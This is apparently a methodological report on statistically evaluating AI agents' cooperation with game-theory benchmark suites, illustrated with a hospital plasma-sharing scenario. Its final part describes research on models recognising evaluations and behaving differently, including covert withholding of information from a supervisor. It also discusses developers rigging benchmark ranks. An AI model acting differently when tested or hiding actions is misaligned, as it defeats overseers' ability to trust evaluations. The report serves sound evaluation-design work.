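*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses similar levels to test AI agents. It first averages repeated attempts at each instance of a task, then averages across instances. To measure the effect of stories, a designer needs many stories for one game. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each economic game a basic version and 40 alternatives that change the narrative and surface form but keep the actions and payoffs the same.

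### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how well a ranking from the sampled scenarios would hold over all scenarios of that kind. When every model plays the same games, its simplest form is:

coefficient = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of games)

The model variance is the part of the differences between models' scores that persists from game to game. The interaction between models and games is a source of error, since a model may score well only because the suite happens to contain games that suit it. Averaging over more games reduces this error. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses the same reasoning to judge a ranking based on six benchmarks, and counts every interaction between models and benchmarks as error.

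The formula omits the variance between games because a game that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. That variance does matter if the authority sets an absolute standard, such as sharing in at least 80 per cent of cases, because more models would pass a suite of easy games.

What counts as error depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. If the authority only wants to know how a model behaves when it could exploit a partner, an advantage that appears only in the Prisoner's Dilemma is part of what it wants to measure. This interaction between model and game is error only if the authority wants to generalise to other games.

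### A worked example with published scores

The scores that Cobben and colleagues published for *GT-HarmBench* are enough for a rough estimate. The estimate uses all 15 models and five of the games. It leaves out No Conflict, where the models' scores hardly differ. All the variances and coefficients are this report's own calculations.

An analysis of variance gives a mean square of 0.0907 for the models and 0.0334 for what remains after removing the averages for models and games. The second figure estimates the interaction variance. Subtracting it from the first and dividing the difference by five, the number of games, gives the model variance.

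| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0115 | 17% |
| Game | 0.0232 | 34% |
| Model-by-game interaction | 0.0334 | 49% |

With one game, the coefficient is 0.0115 / (0.0115 + 0.0334), or about 0.26, which means that scores from two games drawn at random would correlate at only about 0.26. The coefficient rises to 0.63 with five games and first reaches 0.8, a common target, with twelve.

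The interaction figure also includes chance differences between stories and runs, because each model has only one score in each game. But each score is an average over at least 141 stories, so chance can account for only about 2 per cent of the figure. The rest comes from real differences in how the models respond to the games.

The calculation assumes that the five games are a random sample from a larger set and that the 15 models are independent examples of the models the authority might buy. Neither assumption is quite true, because Cobben and colleagues chose well-known games and several of the models come from the same company. The scores also come from self-play, and the interaction includes any effect of the different stories written for each game.

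Even if the assumptions held, 15 models and five games would leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard 95 per cent interval for the five-game coefficient runs from about 0.22 to 0.86, so the number of games needed to reach 0.8 could be from 4 to about 70. A designer should not treat twelve as a rule.

The same variances can be used to calculate how large a lead must be for a test to detect it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives the smallest detectable difference between two systems as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For an average of five games, the error variance is 0.0334 / 5, so the smallest detectable difference is about 23 points. Claude 4.5 Opus averages 0.84 over the five games and leads seven of the other 14 models by more than that. A difference of 9 points, like the one between models A and B, would be too small to show which model would lead over a new set of games.

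### Three ways to spend 100 runs

When the design includes several stories and runs, the error has three parts:

error variance = interaction / games + (model-by-story variance) / (games × stories per game) + noise / total runs

Suppose the model variance is 0.02, the model-by-game interaction 0.04, the model-by-story variance 0.02 and the noise 0.04. These numbers are invented. A designer who can afford 100 runs per model might spend them in one of these ways:

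| Design | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, run 100 times | 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.0004 = 0.0604 | 0.25 |
| One game with 100 stories, each run once | 0.04 + 0.0002 + 0.0004 = 0.0406 | 0.33 |
| Ten games with ten stories each, each run once | 0.004 + 0.0002 + 0.0004 = 0.0046 | 0.81 |

The first design measures one scenario very precisely, but its result may depend on that scenario's game and story. The second averages out the effect of the story, but even with unlimited stories its coefficient could not exceed 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04), or 0.33. Only the third design reduces the largest source of error.

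The thirty scenarios for the two hospitals use six games with five stories each. With these invented variances, and ignoring the suite's other dimensions, one run of each scenario gives a coefficient of 0.70, and 20 runs of each give 0.73. The extra 570 runs hardly improve the ranking. They would be worth doing if the designer also wanted to test whether rewording one scenario changes a model's behaviour, because that comparison needs a precise result from each version.

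New games take more work to add than repeated runs, and they have to be substantially different from one another. If a designer makes ten games by changing the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they will count as ten games in the formula, but the ranking may still not hold for the Stag Hunt.

### What studies of AI benchmarks have found

Several studies from 2026 estimate these variances for AI benchmarks. None is about cooperation in games, but all deal with the same problem of ranking models from a limited set of tests.

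*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work, for example by giving it tools or splitting a task between several copies. The study scored 60,112 answers.

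The benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variation between answers, compared with 1.5 per cent for the model and 0.5 per cent for the scaffold. The benchmark's share does not affect a ranking, because it reflects some benchmarks being harder for every model. The model-by-benchmark interaction does matter for a ranking, and it explained 1.9 per cent, slightly more than the model itself. The rest is mostly variation between individual answers, which largely averages out because there are so many.

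Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a combined safety score, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide mainly because only five models had results for every combination. The estimate rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, fell to 0 on the data before exclusions, and was 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model. The 60,112 answers from so few models are not enough to tell whether a combined score is useful, which is reason enough not to base a purchase on it.

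Adding more tasks only partly solves the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, including web navigation, software repair and customer service. They estimated how reliably each benchmark would rank the underlying models, regardless of scaffold. The reliability coefficients ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and even unlimited similar tasks would have raised them by at most 0.097. On one web benchmark, the coefficient would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

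The limit arises because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. If a model works unusually well in one of them, every additional task repeats that advantage. Similarly, if a suite adds new stories but keeps the same game, and that game suits one model, every new story repeats that model's advantage.

The coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 when Hardy and colleagues ranked complete systems, each with one model in one scaffold. How well the model works with its scaffold is then part of what is being ranked. A health authority buying a finished hospital agent can therefore use a ranking of finished agents, but the ranking may not hold if the supplier moves the same model into different software.

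Adding benchmarks helped more than adding tasks to a single benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project a coefficient of about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for all nine with the same number of tasks. They also estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The projection assumes that new benchmarks are about as informative as the old ones and cost nothing to set up, which would be optimistic for newly written games.

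Using a language model to grade the answers adds another source of error. Tests that only count moves don't need such a judge, but M3-Bench needed one to assess the models' reasons. Anand found that using a single judge imposes the same kind of limit as using a single game, because adding questions can't average out the judge's bias towards certain systems. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, the highest possible coefficient with one judge was 0.600 when estimated from a panel of nine judge models, and 0.798 when estimated from only the six current ones. Whether the limit is acceptable therefore depends on which judges the designer would consider using.

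A reliable score can still be inaccurate. Gringras describes a scoring program that read the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. This error made the gap between two software frameworks appear to be 48 points, when the corrected figure was 15. Rerunning the test with the same program would have reproduced the error every time.

### Using a pilot to plan the suite

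A designer can estimate the variances with a pilot before building the full suite. For the hospital suite, the pilot might run eight models on four games, with five stories per game and three runs per story, for a total of 480 runs. The results would give a first idea of whether to spend the remaining money on more games, stories or repetitions. With only eight models, the estimated reliability coefficient will be very uncertain, so the pilot is better for finding the largest source of error than for predicting how reliable the full suite will be.

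*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this approach on a safety benchmark with three judge models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only a further 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

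Repeating questions was also inefficient on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using a pilot study to decide how to split the same budget between questions and wordings.

The uncertainty reported with the final score should reflect the same sources. An interval based only on repeated runs measures how much the score would change if the same scenarios were run again, so it will be far too narrow for a claim about new scenarios. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors calculated this way were 53 to 70 per cent too small.

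*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to calculate better intervals. The bootstrap resamples the results many times and recalculates the score each time. A hierarchical model estimates all the tasks together, which makes the estimates for tasks with few questions more stable. To support a claim about new games, the designer has to resample whole games. With only five games, even a correct interval will be rough.

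Designers can apply the same methods to differences when their claim is about a pattern of response. The score might be how much more often a model shares with a generous hospital than with a hoarder. Differences contain the noise of two measurements, so they usually need more runs than a simple cooperation rate.

### Four ways to summarise the results

The designer also has to decide how to present a model's results. An average gives one number, and a profile gives one result for each kind of situation. A worst-case score reports only the lowest result, while a head-to-head rating depends on whom a model beats. Four models from *GT-HarmBench* show how much the choice can matter. The first column of scores is the published average, which also includes No Conflict, and the others are calculated here from the remaining five games:

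| Model | Average weighted by number of stories | Average with equal weight per game | Median game | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Claude 4.5 Opus ranks first of the 15 models on every summary measure. Gemini 3 Flash ranks second by its median game, fifth by the equally weighted average, eighth by the published average and eleventh by its worst game. A developer could report whichever measure ranks its model highest without changing any results.

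An average is useful when good results in one situation can make up for bad results in another, as when the score is the number of operations that go ahead and each operation counts equally. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually rank systems by the arithmetic mean on "unspoken utilitarian principles". Designers who use the mean can therefore trade good results against bad ones without having to defend the choice.

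A profile shows where a model does well and where it fails. Flash beats Llama 3.2 3B in four of the five games, but its very low score in the Prisoner's Dilemma puts it 9 points behind in the published average. An authority choosing between the two needs to know that one game causes the gap. However, profiles are harder to read, and each score in them is based on less data than the average. A designer who reports thirty separate scores will find some striking differences by chance.

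The worst score is a suitable summary when a single kind of failure could cause serious harm, since good behaviour during routine transfers cannot make up for betraying a partner in a disaster. But the lowest of many noisy scores tends to fall as scenarios are added, even if the model's behaviour stays the same, so this measure can't be used to compare suites of different sizes. It is safer to average the scores within each group of similar scenarios and use the lowest average, rather than the lowest single score, and to rerun that group before publishing.

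Head-to-head comparisons avoid combining different scales, but they don't always produce a ranking. In *GT-HarmBench*, GPT-5.1 beats GPT-5.2 in three games of five, GPT-5.2 beats GPT-5 Nano in three, and GPT-5 Nano beats GPT-5.1 in three. Some of the margins are tiny, but the cycle shows that majority comparisons can fail to identify a best model. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings has every desirable property for all possible patterns of preferences. *Beyond Arrow* shows that majority comparisons do work when the rankings follow certain regular patterns, so a designer can check whether they do.

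Ratings based on matches also depend on who takes part, as the Concordia finalists' ratings did. Cobben and colleagues paired each model's choices with those of every other model. Pairs that included Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.88 in self-play. Opus had made the same choices in both cases, and the drop came from partners that defected. Opus was still the best partner for 12 of the 15 models. A table of wins would not show this, although it would be useful to a hospital network.

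When a judge compares two answers directly, their order can affect the result. Anand found that direct comparison nearly removed the limit that using a single judge places on reliability, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Showing every pair in both orders lets researchers measure and cancel this effect. Even then, a few votes can determine which system ranks first. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003 per cent of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on such comparisons, was enough to change the leader.

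### Choosing and checking the weights

Every average weights its scenarios, and the weights aren't neutral just because a report doesn't state them. The published average for *GT-HarmBench* gives every story the same weight. Since 490 of the 1,535 stories are Prisoner's Dilemmas and only 141 are Battles of the Sexes, the first game counts more than three times as much as the second. Those counts result from how GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered the stories, not from how often hospitals or governments face each game.

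Llama 3.2 3B leads Gemini 3 Flash by 9 points with these weights but trails it by 0.6 points when every game has equal weight. The 0.6-point gap is too small to be meaningful, and in a repeat of the test with 50 stories from each of the five games, Llama scored 0.757 and Flash 0.734. So Llama's large lead comes mostly from the weights, and the two models are close when the games count equally.

Equal weights are not automatically fairer. If a suite contains five versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and one Stag Hunt, weighting all six equally gives the Prisoner's Dilemma five times the influence of the Stag Hunt. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) studies ways to stop near-copies of a task from dominating an average, and notes that there is no prior reason to treat tasks equally, as there is with voters. The health authority can base its weights on its own records, and the designer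 should set them before seeing the scores.

With a plain average, developers can also work out which scenarios to train on to raise a model's rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how far a developer can raise a model's position by training it on only some of the datasets. Flash trails Claude 4.5 Opus by 0.158 on the equally weighted average, or 0.79 summed over the five games. Raising Flash's Prisoner's Dilemma score from 0.18 to 0.98, the level Opus reached, would add 0.80 and put Flash in first place without any change in the other four games.

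Designers can check whether a ranking depends on the weights by recalculating it under reasonable alternatives. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, scores 13 models on nine measures. It recalculates the ranking after removing each measure in turn, after giving groups of measures equal weight, and after replacing the mean with the median. The ranking based on medians has an agreement of 0.974 with the published one, where 1 means an identical order. In *GT-HarmBench*, by contrast, using the median moves Flash from eighth place to second.

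### When to publish no single number

Gringras proposes a scorecard with no overall score. Its main part is a table with one row for each safety property and one column for each way of deploying the model. An overall average would hide opposite effects like those of one scaffold, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

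If a benchmark publishes only a table, buyers still have to choose, so they will combine the results somehow, perhaps by looking at the first row. A careful designer can probably combine them better, and Hardy and colleagues offer some support for this. They estimated an overall effect for each model, adjusting for which benchmarks and scaffolds it had faced, then compared the resulting ranking with results on four other benchmarks. Agreement averaged 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a simple mean. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a well-constructed single score can evidently give some information about how models will do on new tests.

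Whether to publish one depends on what readers will do with it. For choosing which ten of fifty models to examine more closely, an imperfect ranking may be good enough, because the next round of tests can correct its mistakes. For deciding whether to let a model control a hospital's plasma, the designer should withhold an overall score in any of these cases:

- The generalizability coefficient is low, or its interval is too wide to show whether the ranking would hold.
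- Reasonable changes to the weights alter which model comes first or which models pass.
- The suite combines different claims, such as willingness to share and skill at negotiating.
- A severe failure in one situation could disappear behind good results in the others.

If none of these applies, designers should label the combined score with the population it describes, such as "routine transfers between two hospitals", and report its weights and its uncertainty across games. They should always report the results for each situation as well, so that a hospital with different needs can apply its own weights.

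## Checking the suite against behaviour outside it

A high generalizability coefficient means that a ranking would probably hold over more scenarios of the same kind. The health authority also needs to know whether it would hold for real requests for plasma. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour in situations that the test didn't contain. To establish it, somebody has to forecast what the agent will do and then watch what it does.

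### Making a forecast and checking it

Before the agent starts work, the designer records which behaviour to count, in which setting, and the rate they expect from the suite's results. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, explain that without a prediction recorded in advance, a game's defenders can dismiss a failure by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, and can easily find an analogy after a success. In leading economics journals, 34 papers named 46 real-world settings between them, on topics ranging from charity to military action and the choice of tattoos.

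The next step is to observe the agent in a setting that differs from those in the suite. In an eight-week trial, for example, the agent could recommend whether to grant each request from another hospital, and a manager would have to approve every transfer. The designer should count the agent's recommendations rather than the transfers, because the manager may overrule the agent.

The designer then compares the suite's forecast with two cheaper ones. One comes from a single game, and the other is a simple baseline, such as how often managers granted similar requests last year. Without a baseline, a suite could look accurate only because most requests are routine and nearly any agent would grant them. Here is an invented example, in percentages of requests granted:

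| Kind of request | Observed | Suite | Prisoner's Dilemma | Last year's managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, reliable partner | 90 | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| Routine, partner that has hoarded | 55 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Shortage, reliable partner | 70 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Shortage, partner that has hoarded | 25 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| **Average error** | | **7.5** | **20** | **12.5** |

The suite's forecasts are the most accurate. The single game's are less accurate than the baseline's because they are the same for every kind of request. But if each row contains only 40 requests, even forecasts that matched the agent's true rates would miss the observed rates by about 5 points on average. The suite's lead over the baseline is also 5 points, so the authority would need several times as many requests before relying on that lead.

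This example tests forecasts for one agent across several situations. To test a ranking, the authority would have to observe many models, which it can rarely do. Even with 15 models, the correlation between score and conduct would be very uncertain, as the correlations between games were in *GT-HarmBench*. The authority will also tend to install only models that scored well, so it never learns how the others would have behaved. It can give every candidate the same requests and record the answers without acting on them, but then the other hospitals can't react to those answers.

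### The dispute over laboratory games

Economists have argued for two decades about whether games predict what people do elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, named five influences on behaviour that can differ between the laboratory and the world: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, context, the selection of participants, and the stakes. They expressed the idea as a simple model:

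utility = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here W is the value of the money a person gets from action a when the stakes are v. M is the person's moral gain or loss from the action, which also depends on social norms (n) and on how closely others are watching (s). More scrutiny increases the moral loss from a selfish action, so people should behave better in a laboratory, where they know somebody is recording their choices.

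List's experiments with sports-card dealers are the best-known evidence that behaviour in a test can differ from behaviour outside it. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers about the experiment. There, dealers provided high quality only when their reputation was at risk. When a buyer seemed unable to have the card graded or unlikely to return, the quality of the card had little relation to the price offered.

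Colin Camerer replied that researchers can change most of these features of a laboratory when they want to predict behaviour in a particular setting. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises him as arguing that there is no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a setting fail to predict behaviour there. He also argued that an experiment meant to uncover general principles doesn't need to predict behaviour in any particular setting. Al-Ubaydli and List answered in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody could draw strong conclusions until more experiments connected the laboratory with the settings of interest.

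Camerer's second argument justifies using the Prisoner's Dilemma to study how models respond to incentives. It doesn't help a health authority choose an agent, because that choice depends on a forecast of how the agent will behave in a particular place.

### Comparing games and conduct in the same people

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) made the comparison directly. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants reported how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving money to charity. In the second, they played seven one-shot games: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and a public goods game. In the third, they did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins.

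On the way out, each participant met one of five staged situations. An assistant asked for help carrying two boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Most people carried the boxes (88 per cent) or lent the phone (70 per cent) when asked. Between 33 and 58 per cent gave money, depending on the cause.

The games predicted almost none of people's behaviour outside them. Of 48 correlations between a decision in a game and behaviour outside, only one was statistically significant, and chance would produce two or three. In 11 of 18 regressions, the games explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in what people did. They explained the helpful acts people reported from their past hardly any better.

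Yet the same people were fairly consistent from game to game. Most correlations between their decisions in different games were significant, and several exceeded 0.4. Agreement among games therefore doesn't show that they predict behaviour outside them, and a suite could have a high generalizability coefficient and still fail to predict behaviour in the hospital.

The study's design makes the games look worse, because each participant faced only one situation and no situation had more than 73 participants with usable data. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually have missed a weak but real link. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, the 2019 paper reporting the study, added a meta-analysis of earlier work. The average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, which corresponds to about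 2 per cent of the variation.

### Why some games predict better than others

A game can predict much better if it resembles the setting. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, started from the ordinary dictator game and added features of a charity collection one at a time. A few days after playing, participants walked through a university square where an assistant asked them to donate. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers tracked which links they clicked. The table shows how strongly each game correlated with the two behaviours:

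| Game | Donations in the square | Interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictator game | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives the money | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Players also earn the money first | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| An assistant also collects it in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The last game explained about 43 per cent of the variation in donations. The ordinary game explained 4 per cent, less than the 7 per cent explained by the baseline, which combined personality and empathy questionnaires.

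The final game's correlation of 0.65 is high, but the game was almost the same event as the one it predicted. In both, a woman with a bucket asked people for a donation as they left a session with cash in their pockets. The improvement didn't extend to volunteering, and real donating and real volunteering had a correlation of only 0.02, so no single score could have predicted both well. A plasma scenario that closely copies the hospital's ordering system may likewise predict plasma transfers but not how the agent shares staff.

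The failure comes partly from trying to predict single acts, which depend on mood, hurry and luck. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but predicted much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. So a designer has a better chance of predicting an agent's average behaviour over hundreds of requests than its answer to the next one.

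### What exists for AI agents

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent study for AI agents, comparing the same models' game scores with their conduct in real use. SILICA compares models with people, but its human results also come from laboratory games. Two projects use settings closer to everyday work, but neither tested whether game scores predict behaviour in them.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. An agent can search, send messages, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when search worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a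 business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

A suite of games in which both players move at once couldn't have predicted that bias toward whoever answers first, because nobody in such a game can answer first. If hospitals send their requests by message, an agent might give scarce plasma to whichever hospital writes first, even if the agent shares generously in every scenario of the suite. But the market is also a simulation, with invented customers and businesses, so it is useful as an intermediate check but can't replace a field test.

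In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models spent one week in December 2025 trading real belongings on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to NDTV, 69 people took part, and Claude first interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals without further help, and the employees then handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

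Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market with different models. People with more advanced models got better results, and those who did worse didn't seem to notice. A field check has to record who gained what, because a survey of satisfied hospital managers could easily miss an agent that kept conceding too much.

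Project Deal shows that such a test is feasible, but it is poor evidence about agents in general. All the traders were colleagues at the company that made the models, the stakes were low, and getting a good price is different from treating the other side well. A researcher could turn the design into a test of predictive validity by first running the same models through bargaining games and recording a forecast for each model.

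### Models that notice a test

A language model may behave differently if the prompt looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness", and they measure it in several ways that produce very different figures.

One method is to ask models to tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

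Another method is to count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. This doesn't conflict with the first result, which measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked to look for one. A model may notice a test without saying so, so 13 per cent is closer to a minimum. It may also mention the suspicion without acting on it. Both figures come from models released in 2025, and newer ones may notice more often.

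If models behave differently when they notice they are being tested, a forecast based on the test may be wrong. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) found evidence that this can happen. In it, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a supervisor. These became less common when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they reduced that awareness. The experiments did not involve sharing or bargaining, so the size of the effect on cooperation is unknown.

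Even a moderate effect could make a forecast wrong. Suppose an agent shares 95 per cent of the time when it notices a test and 50 per cent otherwise. If it notices in 30 per cent of the suite's scenarios, its score will be about 64 per cent. If it thinks only 5 per cent of real requests are tests, it will share in about 52 per cent of real requests. A second agent that never notices tests and shares 60 per cent of the time would rank lower in the suite but share more often in the hospital.

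Almost any reader can see that a bare payoff table is an exercise, so this problem is easier to study with stories and simulated ordering systems, which are less obviously tests. The designer can run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test, such as round numbers or a hospital called "Hospital B", and check whether the model shares a different amount. If it does, the version without those signs is probably the better forecast of behaviour outside the test. If it doesn't, the model may have recognised both versions, so the designer should also ask it, in separate conversations, whether each version looks like a test.

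### Is a suite only a larger laboratory?

Thirty artificial scenarios can't establish the level of cooperation in a hospital any more than one can. None of them has real patients, and a computer records every move. Adding scenarios can't average out the effects of features they all share. A sharing rate of 70 per cent in the suite therefore doesn't mean the rate will be 70 per cent in the hospital.

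A suite also measures what makes the rate of a behaviour go up or down, and these effects may carry over outside the suite even when the rate itself doesn't. Kessler and Vesterlund make this argument for experiments with people. The size of an effect carries over only if it doesn't depend on any of the other circumstances that differ between laboratory and field, but its direction carries over as long as those circumstances don't reverse it. They point out that Levitt and List also expect directions to hold more often than sizes.

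A suite can show whether the direction of an effect is stable, which a single game can't. If a broken promise reduces sharing in every game, under every story and in every format, the authority has some reason to expect the same in its hospitals. If the direction already changes within the suite, as it did when Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs, the authority has reason to doubt that it will hold in the hospitals. This argument gives less support to rankings, because two agents can both share less after a broken promise and still swap ranks between the suite and the hospital.

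AI developers also have an advantage over economists, who can't bring a whole card show into the laboratory. Developers can test the exact version of the agent that the hospital will install, using the same ordering software and last year's requests. This removes the problem of unrepresentative participants and much of the difference in context. The trial with real requests is still necessary because the stakes in the test aren't real and the agent may notice that it is being tested. If the suite's forecasts are no more accurate than last year's rates over several hundred requests in that trial, the authority should stop using the score to choose between agents, even if the suite still helps explain why an agent refused to share.
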